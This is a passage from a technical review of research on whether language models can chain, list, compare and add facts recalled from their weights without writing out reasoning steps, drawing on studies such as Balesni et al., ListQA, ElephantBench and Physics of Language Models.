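The number of tokens a model must write depends on the question. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning about Reasoning* that, within the bandwidth model, following k links takes only about k written tokens, however many facts the prompt contains. A majority question over n items takes a number of tokens at least proportional to n. If a model spends ten tokens on each mayor to write the town, the birthplace and a label, twenty mayors take 200 tokens and 10,000 mayors take 100,000, so the model may run out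 of reasoning tokens before it finishes. Computation grows at least with the square of the number of items, because each new token attends to all earlier ones.

In tests with up to 101 items, GPT-5.2 fell to chance on majority questions without reasoning. It was nearly perfect when it could reason, using tokens roughly in proportion to the number of items. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on 101 items but was right only about 75% of the time.

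Written steps help less when the items have no names. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical symbols. The median model lost count after 50, and the best after 627. In 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens, and the median gain was zero. They argue that a note such as "37 so far" is useless if the model can't find the 37th symbol again. Mayors are easier to tally because each line can name the mayor's town.

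### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

The bounds in this section mostly concern information in the prompt. In the proof by Peng and colleagues, Faye's list can reach Xavier only through attention. If the model learned the birthplaces in training, they are in its weights, which the network applies at every position. No message has to carry them, so the limit of n log₂ n bits doesn't apply.

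The bounds also assume difficult inputs. Faye's list is random, and she would need far fewer bits if nearly every mayor had been born in England. Yehudai and colleagues prove only that some text produces a large error, and none of the theorems predicts that a model will fail on twenty mayors.

Peng and colleagues present their theorem as part of a search for the root causes of hallucination, but it can't by itself explain wrong answers about facts learned in training. For those facts too, the second lookup needs the result of the first, so it works in a single pass only if a later layer can still supply Brandt's birthplace.

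## Chaining facts that were learned separately

Suppose a model has learned from one document that Ilse Brandt is the mayor of Tarnbridge, and from another that she was born in Graz. If it has to say immediately where the mayor of Tarnbridge was born, it often fails, even if it recalls each fact correctly when asked about it separately.

When Press and colleagues introduced the compositionality gap in 2022, they asked OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions that combine two facts unlikely to have appeared together in training. Larger versions improved faster on the single facts than on the combinations, so the gap did not shrink, even at 175 billion parameters. This left open whether the models were unable to chain facts or their training had never required it. Some of the right answers could also have come from text that stated them outright.

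### Invented spouses

Balesni and colleagues avoided the second problem by inventing the facts. They made 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birthplace, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. For 450 triplets, the training data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps. These examples encouraged the models to learn a general method. For the other 243 triplets, the training data contained only the single facts, and they kept the two-hop questions for the test. They worded every question and answer in 30 ways.

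They fine-tuned four models on this data: Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they did well on the held-out two-hop questions when they could reason step by step. When they had to reply with only the city, they did no better than chance. A low score can hide partial knowledge, so the researchers also checked the probabilities that the Llama and Qwen models gave to the right cities. These were about the same as for cities drawn at random from other answers, so the models did not favor the right city even slightly.

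Three changes to the setup made Llama 3 8B succeed at least some of the time. In the first, both facts of a triplet always appeared in the same training document. Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model then learns a direct link from Russ to Showing because the two names occur close together, which would be closer to recall than to chaining.

In the second, the researchers skipped the fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with facts from ten other triplets, so the model didn't have to retrieve anything from its weights.

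In the third and most informative change, the researchers made 17 small sets of facts connecting fictional people to real things, such as that one person's favorite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions about the real things, such as who created that person's favorite language. No document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model could not use a shortcut. It recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. If errors on the two facts were independent, perfect chaining would have given about 64%. The model therefore chained about a third of the pairs for which it could recall both facts, a poor result but far above chance.

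A model can thus chain two separately learned facts in one forward pass, provided one of them comes from its main training. Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and could not explain it. If fine-tuning stored facts in a form unsuitable for reasoning, a single fine-tuned fact should break the chain.

### Two-hop sentences in the training text

The failure might disappear if models learned the invented facts during their main training instead of fine-tuning. Karmim and colleagues tested this with their 100,000 invented people, each of whom has one closest friend and one enemy. They added two-hop text to the main training for some of these people, the exposed group, and included only ordinary biographies for the rest. Nobody in one group was a friend or enemy of anyone in the other.

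The added text included implicit sentences, which give the birthday of someone's closest friend without naming the friend, and explicit sentences, which also name the friend. The researchers also wrote both kinds as bare triples of subject, relation and value. After the main training, they fine-tuned the model on questions about three quarters of the exposed people, then tested it on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed group. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest model, a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters.

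| Two-hop text added to the main training | Exposed people, two-hop | Unexposed people, single facts | Unexposed people, two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit sentences | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Explicit sentences | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| Implicit triples | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| Explicit triples | 2% | 37% | 2% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Two-hop accuracy for unexposed people never rose above 2%. In some rows, the model had also lost many single facts about these people, probably because the two-hop text replaced biographies in training, so missing facts could explain part of the failure there. They can't explain it in the rows where single-fact accuracy was 82% or 89%. Without added two-hop text, models with 354 and 774 million parameters did no better than the smallest model, and a model of that size with a Llama-style architecture showed the same overall pattern.

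The results for exposed people may involve less reasoning than they appear to. If the training text already says when the closest friend of Zinedine was born, the model can answer a question about it by recalling that single fact, even though its subject is unusual. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added text creates associations for particular people rather than a reusable method. Three-hop accuracy supports this conclusion, since it stayed at 1% or 2% even for exposed people.

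Explicit sentences contain the same answer plus a helpful intermediate step. They probably fail because the friend's name comes before the date, so the model can predict the date from that name without connecting the date to Zinedine. The same thing happened with single biographies, where the model tied the employer to whatever text preceded it. But this explanation doesn't fit well with the experiment by Balesni and colleagues, in which documents that named the spouse did help, possibly because their model was much larger and had already trained on ordinary text.

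Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, narrowed down which of the two facts must also appear in two-hop training questions. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about abstract symbols. The model saw every fact on its own, but only some also appeared in two-hop training questions. After long training, it could answer new two-hop questions if both facts had appeared in other two-hop questions. Later it also improved on questions where only the second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions. It stayed near chance whenever the second fact had appeared only on its own.

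In the mayor example, a model would need training in finding Brandt's birthplace as the second step of another question, such as one about the president of the local chess club. It could then use the same step for the mayor of Tarnbridge. This would also explain why Balesni and colleagues had some success with Scala. Ordinary text often describes programming languages without naming them, so the model's training had probably used facts about Scala as second steps many times.

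### The order of the layers

The usual explanation for these failures is that the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. Earlier research suggests that it keeps each fact mostly in a few neighboring layers. If the model identifies Brandt at layer 20 but her birthplace is stored in layer 10, the model can no longer look it up. This obstacle differs from the limit on function composition, which concerns how much information attention can move between tokens.

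Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in their small model. The model identified the bridge entity by layer 5 of 8, so the second lookup had to happen in the layers above. But for single-fact questions, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only converted it into output, so the upper layers never learned facts that appeared in training only in single-fact questions. When the researchers trained just the upper layers on these missing facts, the model began to chain them without further training on two-hop questions.

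Layer order can't be the whole explanation. Balesni and colleagues point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, the two facts would be in the right order about half the time, so two-hop accuracy should be around 50% or higher, but it was at chance. They also tried to force the right order by training only the first 12 or so of Llama's 32 layers on the spouses, then only the next 12 on the birthplaces, and then all layers on two-hop questions. The model still failed. Training in stages also damaged its recall of single facts, which weakens the test, but some two-hop success should have remained.

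In a second attempt, Balesni and colleagues trained the model directly on the first step, identifying the bridge entity. They trained the layer 10 vector at the end of a phrase such as "Russ's spouse" either to predict the word "Hay" or to resemble the network's input vector for "Hay". The model learned this for the training questions but not for new ones, and its two-hop accuracy stayed at chance. They suggest that a model represents Hay differently when it is about to output the name than when it uses Hay to look something up, and that training on separate facts never connects the two representations.

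*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides strong evidence for this idea. Shi fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on changed facts about real people, such as a new country of citizenship, then asked two-hop questions, such as who leads the country that person is a citizen of. The models recalled the new facts at least 97% of the time but answered only 30% of 213 two-hop questions correctly, compared with 51% to 54% for the same chains with the original facts. In at least a quarter of the errors, the model gave the bridge entity, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

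Shi then looked at the model's vector for the phrase "the country of citizenship of" that person. In Qwen2.5-7B, at the layer where the second lookup finishes using this vector, it was closer to the new country than to the old one in only 38% of the questions. So the model could output "Japan" and still look up the old country's leader. Shi replaced only this vector with the one the original model produces on reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence. On a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions, this raised accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%.

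If the model can use a correct vector, training it to produce one should help. Shi added a term to the training objective that pulls the phrase's vector towards the model's own representation of the new country, and two-hop accuracy rose to between 62% and 71%, although the training contained no two-hop examples. This result counts against the claim by Karmim and colleagues that exposure to two-hop text is necessary, at least where the model already knows the bridge well, as it does Japan. The method relies on the model's existing representation of the bridge, and a model has no representation of Hay.

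If the second fact is stored too early in the network, another remedy is to send the information through the same layers again, as a looped transformer does. Zhang and colleagues had their model use the same four layers twice, and it then chained facts whose second step had never appeared in a two-hop question.

In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) set a harder test, in which the bridge entity appears in no two-hop training example. A looped transformer answered almost none of these questions, while two versions of a new design answered nearly all of them. The new design turns the bridge entity back into an input vector before the second loop, much as a chain of thought does by writing the name down. But this worked only when the researchers trained the model on the answers alone. When they trained it on every token, as developers train language models,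 accuracy rose and then declined, although the model could still recall both facts.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

All of these explanations assume that a model solves a chain in order. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this holds for two-hop questions but not for longer ones. They studied correct answers by GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B to questions of up to four hops about real facts. To find out what information a vector holds, they inserted it into an unrelated prompt and checked which names the model then produced.

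On two-hop questions, Llama followed the expected order. On average, the bridge entity first became readable at the subject's position around layer 5, and the answer at the end of the question around layer 10. The order reversed on four-hop questions, where the answer became readable around layer 4 and the first bridge entity around layer 6. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts loosely related to the question, including possible answers, and that attention in later layers selects one.

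A simpler reading is that the model often doesn't chain at all. Liu and colleagues did not remove questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, and a shortcut would make the answer surface before the bridge. Their accuracy figures also suggest this reading. When Llama knew all the individual facts, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop questions. If each extra link succeeded as often as the first, the last two figures would be about 35% and 21%. Adding a fourth hop doesn't seem to lower accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with step-by-step chaining. The two readings may also be the same in practice, since recalling likely answers from the words of the question is a shortcut by most definitions.

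### Real facts without shortcuts

Llama 3 8B's results on two-hop questions amount to a gap of 41%, while GPT-4o, a far stronger model, had a gap of about 92% in the test by Yang and colleagues. The questions differ, but much of the contrast probably arises because Yang and colleagues removed the shortcuts.

Yang and colleagues wanted questions such as "In which country did the Summer Olympics take place in the year that Scarlett Johansson was born?" The year is the bridge between the two facts, and the answer is the United States. A model might get this right because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" appear together in thousands of documents, or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a country. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training text. They also removed cases that a model could guess,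 or solve through a partial match between names.

What remained depended heavily on the kind of bridge. The best models of 2024 chained about 80% of the pairs of facts they knew when the bridge was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. No single figure for the gap describes both cases, and the average on a test set can fall almost anywhere between them, depending on its mix of bridges.

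Removing shortcuts also doesn't show what a model does when shortcuts are available. Balesni and colleagues cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on two-hop questions. Lindsey and colleagues found one pathway that goes through the bridge entity and another that goes directly from the question to the answer, so both can contribute to a correct answer.

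### Filler tokens and repeated questions

In January 2026, models scored much higher on a new test of real facts. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Few documents would connect a person's age at death with an element, so the answer is unlikely to appear in training text. Other questions go from such a number to the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Academy Award in a particular year, or to the US state that joined the union in that position. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

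Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions without writing out any steps. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9%. All models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Missing knowledge explains little of this failure, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 99.7% of the single steps right, and 96.8% of the chained questions when it could reason first.

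The best scores relied on filler tokens. The prompt listed the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question, before the model answered. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Repeating the question several times helped about as much as the filler.

A list of numbers may help because it gives the model more places to attempt the two lookups before it has to answer. The network does a full set of computations at every token, and later tokens can draw on the results of earlier ones, so the list could be useful even though it contains no information about the question and the model can't use it to take notes. Repeating the question may help because tokens can't attend to later ones, so the first words can draw on the complete question only in the second copy.

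Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns its reasoning off, so the tester supplied the beginning of the model's reply, showed it 20 solved examples, limited the reply to 20 tokens and counted it as wrong if any reasoning came back. The model could still have reasoned in some cases without showing it. The tester put the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a bit under 10%, partly because Gemini 3 Pro still failed at tasks that are very hard without written steps, including four-hop questions. The unusual setup could also have lowered the scores. The questions come from a few templates, so the percentages may not apply to other kinds of facts.

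The opposite mistake is to test a model without filler or repeats and conclude that it can't chain facts. Opus 4 nearly doubled its two-hop score with 300 meaningless tokens in the prompt, so part of the gap measured with the question alone would disappear with a different prompt.

### Chaining facts in the prompt

When the facts are in the prompt, a model doesn't need to recall anything, so any remaining failure must come from chaining or from reading. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the series that Allen-Zhu and Li began, includes such a test. Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of text each. The prompt contains the birth years of three people, followed by statements that each of three others was born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to complete a sentence with the birth year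 of someone in the second group.

The whole task fits in seven short sentences, and guessing among the three years gives 33.3% accuracy. Nearly every model scored within five points of that. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, which is what a model would score if it solved a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text among the sentences removed most of that advantage. Without the unrelated text, every model correctly answered at least 99% of questions about a directly stated birth year, so the models could read the facts but failed at the extra step.

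These were base models, and the largest each cost about $100,000 to train. A 32-layer transformer has more than enough depth for two lookups. Allen-Zhu concludes that models are slow to learn to chain facts from ordinary text, and recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in training.

Commercial models have since learned to chain facts supplied in the prompt. When a prompt included tables of all the possible facts for each step, Claude Opus 4.5 followed every two- and three-step chain and over 75% of four-step chains, provided that the prompt repeated the question and the tables. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, made no errors on chains of up to ten steps through facts in the prompt, on a test where GPT-5.5 scored 63%. Chaining facts from their weights remains difficult for these models.

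### GPT-6 Astra

Astra has also made large progress on that. One question starts from the inventor whose name Belgrade's airport bears. The model has to count the letters in his surname and give the element with that atomic number. Longer versions replace Belgrade with "the last national capital down the Danube", then the Danube with "the longest river through Ulm", and finally Ulm with "the birthplace of Albert Einstein". The table shows how often Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol gave the right element immediately, with 20 to 50 attempts per question.

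| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Every version has the same answer, so the differences come from the added steps. The last added step requires only Einstein's birthplace, one of the best-known facts in the chain, yet Astra's accuracy fell from 62% to 20%. The model is more likely to have lacked enough computation in the forward pass than to have lacked a fact.

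These questions come from a set of 24 that one person wrote and tried on both models. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. The set is too small and informal to give a precise score, but the models are unlikely to have memorized the answers because the questions were new. OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning on any attempt.

Broader measurements also show a jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long people need for tasks that a model can do half of the time without a chain of thought. The figure was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, and it had been doubling roughly once a year. A later estimate for Astra, on the same collection of tests, is between eight minutes and an hour. That range is less reliable than it looks because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 tests, so the estimate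 includes imaginary harder tests that Astra is assumed to fail. The tests also cover much more than chained facts.

Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. That would fit the experiments on layer order, because a second pass through the layers gives the model another chance to find facts it stores in early layers. OpenAI reportedly credits greater general ability instead. Outsiders can't separate these two explanations, because Astra differs from Sol in more than its architecture.

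### Exposure, prominence and size

These results appear to conflict, since models chain almost no invented facts but, in some cases, more than half of real ones. The most likely explanations are how often the facts have appeared in two-hop text, how well known they are, and how large the model is.

Exposure to two-hop text accounts for most of the difference between invented and real facts. Hay and Showing, like the unexposed people in Karmim and colleagues' work, appear in no such text, while most real entities appear in some. News stories constantly mention "the chancellor's husband" or "the director's home town", which gives a model practice at using people who are described rather than named. Models get even more practice with numbers, because people routinely look up elements, presidents and prize years by number. This may be part of why Gemini 3 Pro did so well on questions whose bridges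 are numbers, although the best models of 2024 did very badly with years.

Shi's result limits this explanation. The models failed to chain the new facts even when they could already perform the second step, and storing the first fact differently fixed most of the problem without any two-hop text. Exposure may therefore matter because it leads a model to store facts in a usable form, which other methods may also achieve.

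The evidence is mixed on whether models chain better-known facts more easily. When the January 2026 test was limited to better-known facts, Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. That selection also changed the mix of question types, and Gemini 3 Pro may be unusually good at recalling the award winners it left out. Prominence probably helps most when a model can barely recall the single facts without reasoning first. Astra failed even when the chain involved a fact as well known as Einstein's birthplace.

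Size alone did little in the controlled comparisons. The gap was no smaller in larger versions of GPT-3, Karmim and colleagues saw no improvement when they made their model six times as large, and GPT-4o failed on invented spouses just as Llama 3 8B did. Gemini 3 Pro and Astra did improve on GPT-4, but they also differ from it in training data, training methods and perhaps architecture. Newer models are not always better, since Opus 4 scored higher than Opus 4.5.

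Teaching Astra the 693 invented triplets and testing it on the 243 held-out ones would separate the effect of exposure from other factors. If it still scored at chance, its success with real facts would depend on connections already present in its training text. If it named the right cities, a better model or a second pass through the layers can make up for the missing exposure.

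## Listing and adding up many facts from memory

"Which mayors in England were born abroad?" is hard to answer from memory because the question doesn't name any mayors. The model has to produce candidates, check where each one was born, and stop when the list is complete. A component question such as "Where was Ilse Brandt born?" only requires the model to recall one fact about a named person. A model could therefore get every component question right and still give a poor list.

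### Producing items and knowing when to stop

In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They converted the output of each layer into scores for possible next words. At every step, attention in the middle layers copied information about the country to the position where the next answer would appear. The feed-forward networks then raised the scores of all three cities, including any already named. In the last few layers, attention to the earlier answers pushed their scores back down, and the model named a new city.

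So the model retrieves the same set of answers each time and excludes the ones it has already given. This mechanism may not explain failures, because Yan and Jia examined only cases in which all three answers were right. Models got all three right for about 70% of the countries but only 10% to 15% of the artists and actors, partly because Yan and Jia required titles to match exactly. They also always asked for three items, so they didn't test whether a model stops when its list is complete.

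Prato, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?*, tested that decision with invented diaries. Each diarist had written one to eight entries, and each entry was a separate training document. They fine-tuned models of up to about 3 billion parameters on all the entries and on complete lists of entries for most of the diarists. They then asked the models for every entry by one of the remaining diarists. An answer counted as correct only if it contained all of that diarist's entries, without errors, and nothing else.

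Small models stopped after a seemingly random number of entries. Larger ones learned to stop at the right point, given enough diarists to train on, and did no worse on people with eight entries than on people with one. All the models did better when the researchers merged each person's entries into a single document, which turns the list into one text to memorize. The Flan-T5 models were almost perfect on merged diaries, but most did badly on separate entries, so their difficulty was in collecting facts from several documents.

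Even the separate entries were easier to collect than most real facts, because each one began with a numbered heading, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", and a model could go through the numbers in order. Documents about foreign-born mayors have no shared heading or numbering.

### How ListQA scores a list

Researchers at Amazon built *ListQA* from 3,765 Wikipedia tables on topics such as sport, politics and film. Human annotators wrote its 9,045 questions, whose answers have 3 to 8 items, with an average of 4.7. Simple questions require only names, while complex ones also require details of each item, such as who received an award nomination and whether they won. Most questions specify a period, so that later events don't change the answer. When the researchers checked 481 questions against their source tables, they found errors in eight.

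Earlier test sets such as QAMPARI and RoMQA, both from 2023, also have questions with many answers, but they score only how much the model's names overlap with the correct ones. *ListQA* also tests whether the model gives the requested details and puts them in the right kind of list.

To score an answer, a program pairs each item in the model's list with at most one item in the reference list, choosing the pairs that give the most words in common in total. Another language model then judges whether the items in each pair mean the same thing, so that "NE Patriots" can match "New England Patriots". Unpaired items count as wrong. Because the pairing is one to one, a model can't get credit twice by naming the same item in two ways.

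Suppose the model lists m items, the reference has n, and c of the model's items are correct. Precision is c/m, the share of the model's items that are right, and recall is c/n, the share of the reference that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2c / (m + n)

If six of the twenty mayors were born abroad and a model lists five names, four of them correct, its precision is 80%, its recall is 67% and its F1 is 8/11, or 73%.

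F1 can reward guesses that are probably wrong. Adding another name raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is above half the current F1, or c/(m + n). In the example, a 37% chance is enough, and for a list that currently scores 36%, a 19% chance is enough. The net score in *AA-Omniscience* rewards a guess only when its chance is above 50%. The F1 prompt also specifies that every answer has between 3 and 10 items. A good F1 score is therefore only weak evidence that a model can judge when its list is complete.

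### Results from memory

When the models answered without thinking, GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 34, with an average F1 of 36.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 35.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on simple questions and 24.9% on complex ones. Errors can compound more on complex questions because an item counts only if its details are also right.

These averages include credit for partial lists, so they don't measure the share of lists that a model completed. Claude Opus 4.6 often recalled part of a list. It averaged 34.6% overall, with a score of zero on 39% of the questions and an average of about 57% on the others.

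Thinking added between 2.7 and 9.2 points to the scores of all eight models that the researchers tested with and without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 60.7%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 56.4%. Neither can run without thinking, so it is unclear how much of their lead comes from thinking and how much from better recall. The researchers didn't test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which would probably score higher than GPT-5.4.

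The length of the list made little difference to scores. Every model did better when the answer had three items than when it had more, but usually by only one to three points, and scores were fairly stable from four items to eight. F1 gives credit for each item, so it stays roughly level if a model finds the same share of items in every list. Long lists are still harder to complete than short ones, because each extra item is another chance for error.

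### What the source page supplies

The researchers then gave nine of the models the Wikipedia page behind each question. They had also tested three of these models with thinking enabled.

| Model | From memory | From memory, with thinking | With the source page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 37.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0% | 36.2% | 75.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0% | 18.7% | 80.5% |

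Gemma 4 31B scored far below Claude Opus 4.6 when answering from memory, but almost matched it when given the page. The page also narrowed Opus's gap between simple and complex questions from 21 points to 3. The weakest model, Ministral 3 3B, still scored only 37.6% with the page, so small models have trouble even when given the facts.

The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is recalling facts from the weights, and that reasoning can't make up for knowledge a model lacks. The results show that strong models can select rows from a table and arrange them as a list. But besides supplying missing facts, the page puts all the candidates in one place and shows where they end, so it would also greatly help a model that knew every fact separately but couldn't gather them.

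One of the *ListQA* questions asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for best feature between 2017 and 2022. A model named three of the four winners. It left out *Kanarie* and included *Wonderlus*, which was nominated but didn't win. The model may never have learned that *Kanarie* won, or it may be able to recall the win when asked about the film but not when asked about the award.

### Searching from the condition to the name

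Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) supports the second explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies that always gave the person's name first, then supplied facts such as the birth date, university and employer and asked for the name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when the question included all six facts about the person and the models had trained on the same kind of question about other people. It improved only when the training text put some of the facts before the name.

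GPT-4 had a similar problem with real text. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

A list question often requires the model to start from a property and find the names that fit it. If most texts about mayors give the name first and the birthplace later, the model learns to get from Brandt to Graz but not from "born abroad" to Brandt. It could instead go through every mayor it can name and check each one, but it usually has to write out the steps to do this.

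Newer models are better at searching in reverse. Calderon and colleagues found that, among facts GPT-5 had stored, thinking cut its disadvantage on reverse questions from 9 points to 2. If most failures on *ListQA* involved facts the model had stored but couldn't retrieve, thinking should have helped more than it did. This favors the view that the facts are missing. However, Claude Opus 4.6 could use only 2,048 tokens for thinking. The reverse questions also had just one answer each, so a model that can find one item from a condition may still miss the other four.

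Matched single-fact questions would help to separate these explanations. A tester could ask about each item in the reference list separately, for example whether *Kanarie* won the award. The tester would also have to ask about losing nominees such as *Wonderlus*, because otherwise a model that always answers yes would get every question right. If the model correctly identifies the winners it left out of its list, it had the facts but failed to gather them; otherwise, the facts were probably missing.

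Asking which film won the award in a particular year would test whether a model can get from an award to a film without having to produce a list. If a model answers correctly for every year but still gives an incomplete list, it has trouble with listing itself. *ListQA* has no such matched questions, so its scores can't be used to measure an aggregation gap.

### Two accounts of one fact

A model can leave out an item even when the full list has only two. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ElephantBench, a closed-book test of 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. For example, one website gives Mother Teresa's birth date as August 26, 1910, and another gives August 27. The researchers looked for such conflicts in web pages that a quality filter would normally remove from training text. They kept a question only if they found independent public sources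 for both answers.

An answer is complete if it gives both accounts and nothing incorrect, partial if it gives just one, and failed if it gives neither or adds something wrong. The best of 32 models was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Of its answers, 52.4% were complete, 45.3% were partial, and 2.4% failed. It would have scored almost 98% on an ordinary test that accepted either account.

From the smallest version of Qwen3.5 to the largest, complete answers rose from 2% to 32%, and partial answers rose from 17% to 59% as the model began to recall at least one account of many more facts. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete answers by 14 percentage points but slightly lowered the share for the two smallest Qwen models. In some cases, reasoning led a model to treat one account as the consensus and leave out the other, so a partial answer doesn't always mean the model failed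 to recall it.

Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in their collection supported each account. Models gave more partial answers and fewer failed ones when the more common account had more support, and more complete answers when the less common account did. The collection is only a stand-in for the models' training text, which is mostly secret, but the pattern fits the earlier evidence that models recall frequent facts better.

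It also suggests that listing may not be what makes these questions hard. Kimi K3's results match those expected from a model that independently recalls one account 95% of the time and the other 55% of the time, so the shortfall could come entirely from poor recall of the rarer account. Asking separately about that account, such as whether any source gives August 27, would help show whether the model had stored it.

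### Comparing and classifying recalled facts

If a question names all the people or things involved, the model doesn't have to search for candidates or decide when to stop. It only has to recall each fact and use it. In 2023, even this was too hard for many models unless they wrote the facts down first.

In Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li used models that could recall nearly all the birth dates and university majors of 100,000 invented people. They asked the models whether someone was born in an even-numbered month, or which of two people was born in a later month. They also gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked the models to compare people's majors by this score. The table shows the results for models trained on questions about half of the people and tested on the other half.

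| Question | Guessing | Answering immediately | Writing the facts first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was A born in a later month than B? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is A's major? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The models needed a surprising amount of training even for the easiest question. There are only 12 months to classify, yet after training on 10,000 people they were right 76% of the time when they had to answer immediately. Practice at writing the month down first didn't help them much when they later had to answer immediately.

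GPT-4 also did poorly at comparisons. It correctly recalled 99% of the birth dates of a set of real people, but when it had to say immediately which of two people was born earlier, it was right 71.1% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1950. For those born between 1900 and 1910, the figure was 52.3%, barely better than chance. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that the weakness might be inherent in this type of model and that making the model larger would not easily fix it.

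### Adding recalled numbers

Later models have largely overcome this weakness for simple sums. The January 2026 test that chained Nikola Tesla's age at death to a chemical element also had models add recalled numbers without writing any steps. For one of its questions, models had to add uranium's atomic number to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both got it right in all 128 attempts.

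On a larger set of questions that required adding two numbers, such as ages at death, atomic numbers or the number of plays Shakespeare wrote, Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Opus's prompt contained each question five times, and Gemini's had filler tokens after the question. Without the repeats and solved examples, Opus scored 64.7%, while Gemini still scored 86.7% without the filler.

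These sums are consistent with the luckiness results. Atomic numbers and ages are already numbers, and models have had a lot of training in adding numbers. The luckiness scores were arbitrary, and the models in Part 3.2 could learn them only from the training questions.

Sums were also easier than chains of the same length. With the same filler, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of two-number sums right but only 60% of two-hop questions, even though a sum requires two lookups and an addition. This is probably because a sum names both subjects, so the model can look up uranium and Euler at the same time instead of one after the other. The addition doesn't require another fact.

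Results on a harder version of the test support this explanation. Models had to add two recalled numbers and then name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, so the added lookup depended on the total. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 36.0% and Opus 4.5's was 7.3%. The two sets of questions aren't perfectly matched, because the harder one didn't include atomic numbers among the numbers to add, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

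The test also included sums of up to ten numbers. Models did better on these than on chains with as many steps, though by less than the tester had expected. The tester had roughly guessed that models would get half of the five-number sums right, but they got fewer.

Many of the wrong totals were close. When Gemini 3 Pro had to add six numbers, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, although the typical total was 288. It must have recalled most of the numbers at least approximately. Its answers also tended to be too low, especially for sums of three or four numbers, perhaps because it sometimes skipped one.

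## Inferring an unstated quantity from many training documents

A model that adds up six recalled numbers combines them as it answers, but sometimes information can be combined earlier, during training. Suppose no document says where Tarnbridge is, but hundreds of documents each mention its distance from some other town. Training on all of them could teach the model roughly where Tarnbridge is, which it could then recall like any other fact.

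The strongest evidence that models infer an unstated quantity from many training documents comes from *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), which calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses "out-of-context" for any conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning, none of which is in the text the model can currently read. This includes answering a two-hop question without written steps. In the inductive kind, the model infers something from many separate observations in its training data.

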